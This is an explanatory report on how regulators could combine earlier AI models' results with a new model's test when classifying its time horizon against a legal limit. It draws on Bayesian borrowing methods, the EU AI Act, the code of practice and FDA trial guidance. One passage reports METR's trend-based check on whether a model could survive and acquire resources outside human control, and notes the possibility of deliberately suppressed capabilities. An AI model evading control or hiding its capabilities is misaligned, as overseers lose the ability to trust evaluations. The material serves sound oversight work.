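The same conflict affects the coverage of a 95% interval. An interval based on the test alone has 95% coverage whatever the model's true horizon, but one that also uses the prior has 95% coverage only on average over models whose horizons follow the prior. In the slides *Calibrated borrowing*, Röver (2025) calls average coverage a "marginal" property and coverage at a given true value a "conditional" one.

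In the invented case, conditional coverage is 99.5% for a model with a true horizon of 4 hours, 78% at 8 hours and 10% at 16 hours. It is below 95% for every model with a true horizon under 2.7 hours or over 5.9 hours. If the prior is right, about a quarter of models fall outside that range, and coverage above 95% for the rest brings the average up to 95%.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior's centre and spread from the results of many similar units. In 1983 the statistician Carl Morris proposed intervals of this kind. Their basic form, before any correction for having estimated the prior, is

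$$m \pm 1.96\, s\sqrt{w},$$

which is the hierarchical model's posterior interval, with posterior mean *m*, measurement error *s* and weight *w* on the unit's own result. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, asked what happens if the true values are not normally distributed. Even average coverage can then drop to 74%, which is 1 − 1/1.96², and the shortfall can be larger when there is more shrinkage.

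At the invented case's weight of 0.49, the same calculation gives average coverage of at least 93% for any distribution with the assumed centre and spread. Assuming a bell curve therefore does fairly little harm here, but getting the centre or spread wrong would do far more.

Armstrong and colleagues keep the same estimate but lengthen the interval to allow for the bias from shrinkage. They find the distribution of true values that would cause the most misses for a given spread, then make the interval long enough that its average coverage is 95% even under that distribution. The robust interval for the new model runs from 2.7 to 8.7 hours, so the model no longer clears the limit. They recommend a version that also estimates from the data how common extreme deviations are. When the true values are normally distributed and the weight on the test is at least 0.1, this version's interval is at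 most 11.4% longer than the ordinary one. In the invented case, however, an interval only 2% longer would reach the limit.

The robust interval still guarantees coverage only on average across units. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up protection for each individual unit, and argue that anyone who uses shrinkage estimates has already made that choice. Economists use such estimates for large numbers of teachers, schools, hospitals and neighbourhoods. Under a legal limit, models much stronger than predicted get intervals that are too low, which puts the public at risk if those models are cleared. The intervals are too high for models much weaker than predicted, so their developers may face restrictions that the models' own results would not justify.

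Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, found a similar pattern in simulations based on radon data from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. Empirical Bayes intervals had average coverage of about 95%, but coverage for individual counties ranged from 91% to 98%. It was lowest for the counties furthest from the average, including those with unusually high radon, where residents would most want a reliable figure.

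A regulator also has fewer units than the economists do. The guarantee assumes enough data to estimate the centre and spread well, and a handful of releases is too few. It also means "about 95% of these intervals are right" only if the errors are not too strongly related, which is doubtful when every model faces the same tasks.

### Intervals that use a prior and keep exact coverage

An interval can use a prior and still have 95% coverage for every model. The statistician John Pratt worked out how in the early 1960s, and Yu and Hoff extended the method to cases where the measurement's standard deviation is unknown and the prior comes from other groups.

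A 95% interval contains every horizon that a test with a 5% error rate would not reject. An ordinary interval divides the 5% equally, rejecting a horizon if the measurement is among the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of results that a model with that horizon would produce. Pratt let the division depend on the horizon. Let *a*(*θ*) be the share of the 5% assigned to low measurements when the true value is *θ*. Whatever the share, the total stays at 5%, so coverage stays at 95%. With a normal prior, the interval has the shortest expected length if *a* satisfies

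$$\Phi^{-1}\big(0.05\,a\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(0.05\,(1-a)\big)=\frac{2s(\theta-\mu)}{\tau^2},$$

where *μ* and *τ* are the prior's centre and spread. For horizons well above the prediction, *a* is close to one. Almost the whole 5% then applies to low measurements, which are the ones the prior leads the analyst to expect.

The new model's 6 hours is fairly close to the predicted 4, so its interval shrinks from 3–12 hours to 3.3–10.7, about 15% shorter in doublings. Armstrong and colleagues cite Pratt's finding that no method with exact coverage can shorten an ordinary 95% interval by more than 15% on average. Yu and Hoff gained more on the radon data, where ordinary intervals were on average 30% wider than theirs. Many counties had so few homes that their ordinary intervals also had to allow for a poorly known standard deviation.

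If the prior is wrong, the interval gets longer instead. If the new model's measured time horizon had been 32 hours, its ordinary interval would be 16 to 64 hours, and Pratt's interval would be 6.5 to 57 hours. Coverage would still be 95%, but the regulator could no longer say that the model was above the limit.

At a fixed limit, the method gains less than the shorter interval suggests. At the 8-hour limit, the share *a* is almost 1, so the chance of false clearance is 5% instead of 2.5%. The cutoff rises from 4 hours to 4.5, and a model with a true horizon of 4 hours is cleared 62% of the time instead of 50%. A plain one-sided test with a 5% error rate would give the same result without a prior. If the regulator requires a 2.5% error rate at the limit, the cutoff returns to 4 hours, as Kopp-Schneider's result implies.

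The method caps the rate of false clearance that a bad prior can cause. However low the prediction, the cutoff for clearing a model cannot exceed 4.5 hours, so a model at the limit is falsely cleared at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the predecessor's errors are correlated with the new model's. Exact coverage does not hold in that case, because Yu and Hoff's proof requires the prior to be independent of the new measurement. But a low prediction makes it harder to show that a model is above the limit. With Pratt's interval and a 4-hour prediction, a model would have to measure about 60 hours before a regulator could be confident that it is above 8, whereas with an ordinary interval it would only have to measure more than 16.

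## How can the weight of earlier evidence be limited?

Suppose the new model in the invented case came from a new training method and had a measured time horizon of 16 hours instead of 6. Its test alone would give an interval of 8 to 32 hours. Adding the prior centred on 4 hours, with a spread of 0.5 doublings, would lower the estimate to 7.9 hours (4.9 to 12.8). The upper end would still be above the limit, so the model would not clear. But a regulator who classified models by their estimates would put it in the laxer class because of results from earlier models trained without that method.

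A normal prior removes the same share of the gap between prediction and measurement, here 51%, no matter how wide the gap is. Statisticians who borrow results from earlier drug trials have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), divides the remedies into two groups. Static discounting reduces the weight of old data by an amount that does not depend on the new result. Dynamic discounting reduces it more when old and new results disagree.

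### A fixed discount

The standard static method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define as

$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

*D*<sub>0</sub> stands for the earlier data, *L* for their likelihood and *π*<sub>0</sub> for the analyst's prior before seeing any data. The earlier data count in full when *a*<sub>0</sub> is 1 and not at all when it is 0. Raising a normal density to the power *a*<sub>0</sub> multiplies its precision by *a*<sub>0</sub>, so the posterior mean becomes

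$$m=\frac{y/s^2+a_0\,\mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2+a_0/\tau^2}.$$

Giving the prior half weight in the invented case lowers its precision from 4 to 2, which widens its spread from 0.5 to 0.71 doublings. If the measured time horizon is 6 hours, the estimate is then 5.2 hours (3.0 to 9.2), and the model no longer clears. If the measured time horizon is 16 hours, the estimate is 10 hours (5.7 to 17.5), still well below the measurement.

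Choosing the discount is no easier than choosing the between-version spread, because the two are equivalent. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved this for normal data. If an analyst starts from the predecessor's test result alone, with measurement error *s*<sub>0</sub>, and the new version's true horizon varies around the prediction with standard deviation *d*, the matching discount is

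$$a_0=\frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2+d^2}.$$

With an error of 0.51 doublings and a spread of 0.5, this gives 0.51. An analyst who builds the spread into the prior and also halves the prior's weight allows for differences between versions twice. That may be sensible caution, but the analyst should do it deliberately.

The weight can also decide the result. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 183 patients, borrowing from an earlier trial with 823, and tried five priors for the weight. The 95% interval for the treatment's effect included zero under all but one of these priors, which gave the earlier trial an average weight of 0.53 after the analysis. Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single prior. Their method also allows a separate weight for each earlier dataset, so a regulator could give less weight to a distilled version, or to one measured on an older task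 suite.

### Letting the results set the discount

An analyst can instead give *a*<sub>0</sub> its own prior and let the data determine how much to borrow, but one new test contains very little information about this. In the invented case, a measured 6 hours is only 1.09 times as probable under full weight as under half weight. Even a measurement of exactly 4 hours, matching the prediction, would be only 1.22 times as probable. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that conflicting data can drive the weight to zero under this method, but no amount of agreement can drive it to one. *Bayesian analysis using power priors* recommends considering a fixed weight based on expert opinion, since an estimated weight may discount the earlier data far more than the analyst wants.

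The commensurate prior, which Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*, developed, centres the new value on the old one and treats the distance between them as unknown. With a term *g* for expected growth, it becomes

$$\theta\mid\theta_0,\kappa\sim N\!\left(\theta_0+g,\ 1/\kappa\right),$$

where *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the predecessor's true horizon on the log2 scale. A large *κ* means that the new version should be close to the prediction, so the analysis borrows more. The analyst gives *κ* a prior, and a surprising test result shifts the posterior towards small values.

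Averaging over spreads of 0.5 and 1 doubling, as in the earlier hierarchical analysis, is a simple version of this. If both spreads are equally likely beforehand, the larger one has a probability of 44% after a measurement of 6 hours and 87% after a measurement of 16 hours. The estimate for the model measured at 16 hours is 11.4 hours, compared with 7.9 under the fixed spread. The prior for *κ* still matters a great deal. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, acknowledge that variation between studies is notoriously hard to assess from a few earlier ones.

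### Adding a vague component

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, add a vague component to the prior, which takes over when the old evidence turns out to be a poor guide. In its normal form, this robust mixture is

$$\pi(\theta)=\omega\,N(\mu,\tau^2)+(1-\omega)\,N(\mu,\tau_v^2),$$

where *ω* is the weight on the informative component and *τ<sub>v</sub>* is the much larger spread of the vague one. After the test, the posterior is again a mixture. The odds on the informative component are multiplied by how much better it predicted the result:

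$$\frac{\tilde\omega}{1-\tilde\omega}=\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}\cdot\frac{f(y\mid\text{informative})}{f(y\mid\text{vague})}.$$

Each *f* is a normal density centred on the prediction, with the component's variance plus the measurement variance *s*².

For example, suppose the informative and vague components start with equal weights, and the vague one has a spread of 2 doublings, which covers horizons from about 16 minutes to 60 hours. A measured horizon of 6 hours is 2.2 times as probable under the informative component as under the vague one, so the informative component's weight rises from 50% to 68%. A measured horizon of 16 hours is about 11 times as probable under the vague component, so the informative component's weight falls to 8%.

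| Method | Estimate if the model measures 6 h | Probability of 8 h or more | Estimate if it measures 16 h | Probability of 8 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 6 h (3 to 12) | 21% | 16 h (8 to 32) | 97.5% |
| Full prior | 4.9 h (3.0 to 7.9) | 2% | 7.9 h (4.9 to 12.8) | 48% |
| Half weight | 5.2 h (3.0 to 9.2) | 7% | 10 h (5.7 to 17.5) | 78% |
| Commensurate, spread 0.5 or 1 | 5.1 h (3.0 to 9.2) | 6% | 11.4 h (5.9 to 21.9) | 85% |
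| Robust mixture | 5.2 h (3.0 to 9.6) | 7% | 14 h (6.5 to 28) | 92% |

When the measured time horizon is 6 hours, the three safeguards give nearly the same answer, and none of them clears the model. They differ at 16 hours, where the mixture stays closest to the measurement. Its interval is slightly wider than the one from the test alone because the analyst is still unsure which component of the mixture applies.

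The mixture does no better than the half-weight prior at preventing false clearance. Both clear a model that measures under 4.9 hours, which falsely clears about 8% of models with a true horizon of exactly 8 hours, compared with 22% for the full prior. The mixture helps more when a regulator wants to show that a model is above the limit. For the whole interval to lie above 8 hours, the model would have to measure 44 hours with the full prior, 27 with the half-weight prior, 19 with the mixture and 16 with the test alone.

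Making the vague component wider can give the informative component more weight rather than less, because a very wide distribution gives every particular result a low probability. With equal starting weights and a vague spread of 10 doublings, the informative component keeps 22% of the weight after a measurement of 16 hours. With a spread of 100 doublings, it keeps 74%, and the model that measured 6 hours clears again.

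In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the weight and the spread of the vague component together. They ask experts which result would leave them 50% confident that the old data are relevant, then solve for the weight. If a regulator answered with a measured time horizon of 8 hours, the informative component would get a weight of 45% with a vague spread of 2 doublings, but only 16% with a spread of 10. Experts can also answer this question much more easily than one about mixture weights.

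### Checking for conflict

A regulator could also keep the ordinary prior and test whether the new result contradicts it. The usual check divides the gap by the standard deviation that the prior and the measurement error together imply:

$$z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} .$$

In the invented case, the denominator is 0.71 doublings. A measured 6 hours is 0.8 standard deviations from the 4-hour prediction, which is unremarkable. A measured 16 hours is 2.8 standard deviations away, and a gap at least that large would occur about once in 200 times if the prior were right.

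If the regulator flags results more than 1.96 standard deviations from the prediction, a model's measured horizon must exceed 10.6 hours for it to be flagged as unexpectedly strong. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours would be flagged 88% of the time, but one with a true horizon of 8 hours would be flagged only 22% of the time, because the test is noisy. With a perfect test, the threshold would be 7.9 hours, and the check would catch every model at the 8-hour limit.

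A more serious weakness is that the check never catches a false clearance. With the full prior, a model clears only if it measures under 6.1 hours, but the check flags strong models only above 10.6 hours. A model that has improved more than expected gets cleared when bad luck in the test makes it look like its predecessors, and the prior and data then seem to agree. To flag even the strongest results that clear, the regulator would have to flag everything above 6.1 hours, including about a fifth of models when the prior is right.

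Conflict checks are more useful when the prior is far too confident. With a prior spread of 0.25 doublings, a model with a measured time horizon of almost 30 hours could still be cleared, but the check would flag any measurement above 8.7 hours.

Some methods use the check to set the mixture's weight. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes one that gives the vague component only enough weight to remove the conflict. With a two-sided 5% check and a measured horizon of 16 hours, that weight would be about 14% and the estimate would be 11.7 hours. With a measured horizon of 6 hours, the weight would be zero, so the original prior would apply in full and the model would clear.

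Dynamic methods also have trouble when the earlier and new data conflict moderately. Ratta and colleagues considered a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and a prior equivalent to another 100 controls. When the old and new controls matched, a robust mixture raised power from 60% to 80%. When they differed moderately, the type I error rate rose from 5% to as much as 17%. Widening the mixture's vague component, with the weight adjusted to match, hardly changed that maximum.

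### How many tests is the prior worth?

A prior's effective sample size is the amount of new data that would carry the same information. In a trial that counts how many patients respond, a Beta(3, 7) prior carries as much information as data from ten patients, three of whom responded. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls such numbers pseudo-counts. For a power prior, the effective sample size is roughly the discount times the number of earlier observations, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026).

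For a time horizon, the natural way to measure the prior's weight is to divide its precision by the precision of the model's own test. In the invented case, the undiscounted prior has a precision of 4 and the test has a precision of 3.84, so the prior is worth 1.04 tests, slightly more than everything the regulator learned by testing the model. At half weight, the prior is worth 0.52 tests.

The between-version spread limits how many tests the earlier evidence can be worth, however many earlier versions there are. Even perfect knowledge of the predicted value is worth only 0.26 tests with a spread of 1 doubling, and 4.2 tests with a spread of 0.25 doublings. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* likewise emphasises fairly assessing how similar the control groups of different trials are.

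A mixture prior has no single effective sample size, because its influence depends on the result. The FDA recommends reporting the effective sample size across the whole plausible range of outcomes, along with its average and maximum, and reassessing it after the trial. The agency advises against using the rise in type I error to measure a prior's influence, partly because that calculation assumes no effect while the prior assumes one. A regulator worried about false clearance would still want both the effective sample size and the rise in type I error.

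### Capping the prior's share

A regulator could write a cap directly into the rule. Let *c* be the largest share of the total precision that may come from the prior. The discount then has to satisfy

$$a_0\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{s^2},$$

and cannot exceed 1. A cap of one-third gives a discount of 0.48 in the invented case, close to the half-weight result. The new model clears only if the prior supplies at least 50% of the precision, so any lower cap would keep it in the stricter class. A rule that the model's own test must count for more than everything else would be easy to explain, and it would be enough to settle this case.

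The cap also removes an incentive to run weak tests. Without it, the prior has more influence on the result as the test gets weaker. Suppose a smaller test again measures 6 hours, but with a standard deviation of 1 doubling, so its own interval runs from 1.5 to 23 hours. With the full prior, the combined interval ends at 7.96 hours and the model clears. The model would clear even with no test, because 95% of the prior lies between 2.0 and 7.9 hours. Under a one-third cap, the combined interval ends at 15.9 hours, and a developer who wanted a narrower interval would have to pay for more testing.

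Capping the prior's weight does not solve the problem of jumps in time horizon, since the estimate for a model measured at 16 hours would still move a third of the way towards the prior, to 10 hours. Applying the cap to the informative half of a robust mixture would give an estimate of 13.5 hours. A regulator could also let the prior move a model only into a stricter class.

### Fixing the settings before the test

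Every safeguard adds settings, and in a borderline case each of them can change the class. With the measured 6 hours already known, an analyst could clear the new model or refuse to by adjusting any one of these:

| Setting | The model clears if | The model does not clear if |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on the full prior | 0.96 or more | lower |
| Weight of a vague component with a spread of 2 doublings | under 3% | higher |
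| Spread of a vague component with half the weight | 100 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Cap on the prior's share | 50% or more | lower |

The regulator therefore has to fix the discount or mixture weight, the vague component's centre and spread, and the cap before the new model is tested. It also has to set the threshold for any conflict check in advance, and decide what happens when a result crosses it, such as more testing or dropping the prior. If analysts decide afterwards whether a conflict matters, developers will argue for keeping the prior when it lowers their model's estimate and for dropping it when it raises the estimate. A dynamic method may let the weight depend on the result, as long as the formula is fixed beforehand.

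FDA asks trial sponsors to specify and justify the full prior in the protocol, and to describe both the sources they used and those they left out. It notes that choosing the borrowing method before seeing the earlier trials' results can be an advantage. This is rarely possible for AI models, because earlier models' horizons are usually public. A regulator could get some of the same protection by setting one discount on earlier evidence for all developers instead of negotiating it for each model.

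FDA also expects sponsors to report how the conclusion changes with different amounts of borrowing. *bayprior* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, can already produce such a report, with the prior, the conflict checks and results under sceptical and robust alternatives in one document. Its example gives the vague component a weight of 20%. With that weight and a spread of 2 doublings, the new model in the invented case would have a 4% probability of being at or above the limit, which is too high for it to be cleared. The regulator would also have to say in advance which analysis decides the class, because the full prior and the mixture would lead to different classes.

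## Who already lets evidence about earlier cases count?

Several public authorities already decide new cases partly on evidence from earlier or similar ones. The main example in AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which uses training compute to determine which models face its strictest rules for general-purpose AI.

### The EU's presumption from training compute

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because measuring those capabilities for every model would be difficult, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July,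 still contains the threshold.

Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the stricter class. The Commission's guidelines invite developers to support their case with benchmark results, including results forecast from scaling analyses.

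The Act relies on the relationship between compute and capability in earlier models. This resembles a trend prior based on compute, except that it can only move a model into the stricter class. A model below the threshold is not presumed safe, and the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

A similar presumption would settle the invented case without narrowing the interval. Suppose a law presumed that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute had a time horizon of at least 8 hours, and the new model's training exceeded that amount. Its developer would then have to show that the horizon was below 8 hours, and couldn't do so with an interval of 3 to 12 hours. The burden of proof would decide the class, so the regulator would not need to estimate a between-version spread.

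A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. It can also miss models trained more efficiently. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms make compute 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, two years after a model reaches the threshold, a developer could match it with about a twelfth of the compute.

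Later versions of a model can also inherit its class, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, for changes by another company, the guidelines use an indicative test of whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Inheriting a class is cautious when it is the stricter one, but inheriting the laxer class would be risky under a limit set in hours, because further reinforcement learning on the same base model could raise its time horizon a lot.

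### Similar models under the EU's code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission still offers the July 2025 text.

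The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows less outside scrutiny of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer has reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well. Under the code, a developer is assumed to know its own models this well. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

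The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

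The developer of a qualifying model does not have to obtain an independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of the model's safety report. It must still identify the model's risks, run its own tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the clause.

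In that example, evidence about a stronger model counts toward a weaker one. The invented case would need the reverse, because the predecessor has a 2-hour horizon and the successor is measured at 6 hours. The successor would fail the second condition, so the code offers no precedent for clearing it on its predecessor's results. The code would be more useful if the 6-hour model had already passed a full assessment and its developer wanted to release a smaller version.

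Even then, measurement error makes the comparison difficult. If two models were equally capable and their errors on ten benchmarks were independent, the new one would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than the other on all ten. The code's margin of error prevents some of these accidental failures. But Samwald and colleagues also require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error, which makes the test harder to pass.

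A time-horizon example shows how wide such a margin might be. Suppose the reference model measures 6 hours, both measurements have a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that the new model is no stronger. The new model would have to measure under 2.6 hours if the errors were independent, but only under 4.2 hours if they had a correlation of 0.8. Shared errors help here because the code compares two models, and errors common to both partly cancel.

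If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the code gives the developer six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A regulator that used a prior could adopt the same rule and reopen a classification when a correction changed the earlier results it relied on.

Forecasts have a separate role in the code, which is to help developers plan safeguards. They do not replace the assessment of a finished model. For most serious risks, developers define tiers by capability and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimates may be probability distributions and may draw on forecasts made with other companies. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, their safety margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. By the same principle, a regulator that had often predicted horizons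 too low would have to leave more room below the limit.

### Safety assessments that rely on trends

In its late-2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a capability trend to help judge whether OpenAI's further development over the next six months could produce a model capable of speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or of surviving and acquiring resources outside human control. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's measured time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was in line with the existing trend.

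METR then projected the trend forward. In each bootstrap sample, it estimated the growth rate of OpenAI's models together with the new model's horizon. It started the projection 60 days before the release because it assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models internally by then. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable variations of the method would stay under 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger. It concluded that further development posed a low risk if the trend held.

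The conclusion depended on both the trend and assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that the model's capabilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, that nobody had deliberately suppressed them, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR could not rule out a break in the trend, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

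METR's task suite could barely have measured a horizon as long as the projected one. An imaginary agent that matched the best result any model got on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. Both figures are too high for any real agent because they use the luckiest result on each task. The projection was also less extreme than it may have looked at the time, since by early 2026 Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, although on METR's enlarged suite.

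METR took a high percentile of the projected trend and asked whether even that would be safe, which is nearly the opposite of using the trend as a prior that helps to clear a model. In the invented case, six months of growth plus METR's 60 days, at one doubling every seven months, would raise the estimate from 6 hours to about 13. The upper end of the interval would rise from 12 hours to about 26, even with the growth rate treated as exact. The trend that supports clearing the new model therefore also implies that its successor will probably exceed the limit.

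Anthropic looks for signs that AI is accelerating AI research in the trend of its models' scores on a general capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after it. If the later slope divided by the earlier one is above one, progress has sped up. For Claude Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where the lines met, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's 2026 system card.

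Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In a passage of the card that andsoitis quoted on a discussion forum, the company attributed the acceleration to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the AI models then available. The decision therefore depended on Anthropic's explanation of the trend, which outsiders would need internal evidence to check.

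The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the older trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* includes a comment quoting Anthropic's figures, in which Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 index points above a line fitted to eight earlier models and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 less than one month. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's gap to be within the error of the historical trend. A regulator who had expected the next release to be as far above the line as Mythos Preview would have overestimated Opus 4.7's score.

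When their tests become too easy, developers may rely on weaker evidence than trends. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic's judgement that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A well-documented prior would at least be easier for outsiders to check than employees' opinions.

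### The FDA's rules for borrowing in drug trials

The most detailed official advice on borrowing comes from medicine. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials cites Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections of the gut. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial of the same product. That analysis supported the treatment's effectiveness, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. Borrowing can therefore contribute to a licensing decision in a field where mistakes harm people.

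The guidance is a draft and does not bind companies or the agency. Public comments opened on 12 January, according to FDA's short summary of the guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). The draft is good evidence of what the agency's statisticians consider sound practice, but a regulator could not cite it as settled law.

#### Justifying the prior

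A company that wants to borrow has to explain why it can't reasonably run a trial without borrowing. Companies have proposed borrowing most often for children's medicines and rare diseases, where there are few patients to recruit. An AI regulator would find it harder to argue that borrowing is necessary, because a developer or regulator can pay for more long tasks. These tasks are expensive, but a million dollars is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

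The company also has to show that the earlier evidence is relevant. FDA's criteria include differences in how the studies measured the outcome, the age of the data and changes in medical practice since. For AI models, the equivalents would be a different task suite, an old release date and a new training method. FDA prefers data on individual patients to published averages because they let reviewers examine and adjust for differences between the studies. An AI regulator would likewise want the result of every earlier run on every task, so that it could refit the same type of curve to each model's results.

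The search for evidence has to include results that count against the drug. The FDA wants companies to set the rules for including studies before they begin a systematic search, and to show that they did not select only the favourable ones. A developer that proposed a prior for its new model would similarly have to include earlier versions that improved faster than expected.

The guidance illustrates the danger of too strong a prior with a drug already proven in adults. If researchers carried over the adult results without any discount, those results alone would meet the usual standard of proof for children, and they would often outweigh whatever the children's trial found. The undiscounted 4-hour prior in the invented case has the same fault, since it would clear the new model before anyone tested it.

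#### Choosing a standard of proof

FDA usually writes the standard for a Bayesian trial as

$$\Pr(d>a)>c,$$

where *d* is the size of the treatment's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and *c* is the required probability. For a time horizon, *d* could be the number of doublings by which the true horizon falls short of the limit, and *a* could be zero. A model would then clear if the probability that its horizon is below 8 hours exceeded *c*.

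The guidance describes three ways to choose the standard. In the first, the company sets *c* so that the chance of approving an ineffective drug is at most a fixed figure, typically 2.5%. FDA considers this suitable for some complex trials that do not combine several sources of information. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed that applying this limit to a borrowing rule can cancel the gain in power.

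A second approach is to take the posterior probability at face value. If there is a 98% probability that a drug works, the agency decides whether the 2% probability that it does not is low enough. This approach requires a prior that accurately reflects all the outside evidence.

The third approach weighs the consequences of each mistake. Let *k* be the harm of a false clearance divided by the harm of restricting a model unnecessarily, and let *p* be the probability that the model's horizon is at or above the limit. Clearing the model causes less expected harm if

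$$kp<1-p,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

A regulator who requires a 97.5% probability therefore treats a false clearance as 39 times as harmful as an unnecessary restriction. The table applies the three approaches to the new model's measured time horizon of 6 hours.

| Standard for clearing the model | Full prior | Half-weight prior | Test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2.5% false clearance at a true 8 hours | no | no | no |
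| At least 97.5% probability of being below 8 hours | yes | no | no |
| False clearance 3 times as harmful | yes | yes | yes |
| False clearance 10 times as harmful | yes | yes | no |
| False clearance 100 times as harmful | no | no | no |

A regulator can clear the model without any borrowing if false clearance is only three times as harmful as unnecessary restriction. If it is 100 times as harmful, even the full prior is not enough to clear the model. The prior matters most between these extremes, so the regulator would have to decide how much worse false clearance is before it could say whether borrowing was worthwhile.

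#### Simulating the errors

Companies have to estimate how often their method would reach the wrong conclusion, usually by simulating many trials. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company uses to analyse the data, from the design prior, which generates the true effects in the simulation. Testing one analysis prior against several design priors shows what happens when the assumptions are wrong. The agency also asks for pessimistic design priors and for simulations in which the prior conflicts with the new data, including some where the drug has no effect.

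FDA suggests that companies can use simulations to show that wrong decisions remain very unlikely when the two priors differ. The earlier calculation with 1,000 models is a simulation of this kind. When the 4-hour prediction was right, the full prior cleared 804 models, and the share of those at or above the limit was 0.4%. When the true horizons scattered around 8 hours instead, it cleared 293, and the share was 15%. With the test alone, that share would have been about 4%. The full prior in this invented case would therefore fail FDA's check.

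The agency also wants a comparison of complex designs with simpler alternatives, the simulation code, and a full report. An AI regulator could adopt these requirements almost unchanged, because none of them depends on the product being a drug.

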